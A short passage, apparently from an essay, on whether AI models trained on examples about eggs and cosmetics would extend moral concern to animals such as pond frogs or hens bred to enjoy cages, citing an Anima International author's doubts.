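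This would help with the shed, at least when the company that buys its eggs uses such an AI. It is much less clear what a model trained on examples about eggs and cosmetics would conclude about the frogs in the pond, or about hens bred to enjoy their cages. Anima International's author would leave many such questions to more capable AI, but would not rely on it to discover that compassion and fairness extend to animals. Many intelligent people who believe deeply in both give animals almost no moral weight.
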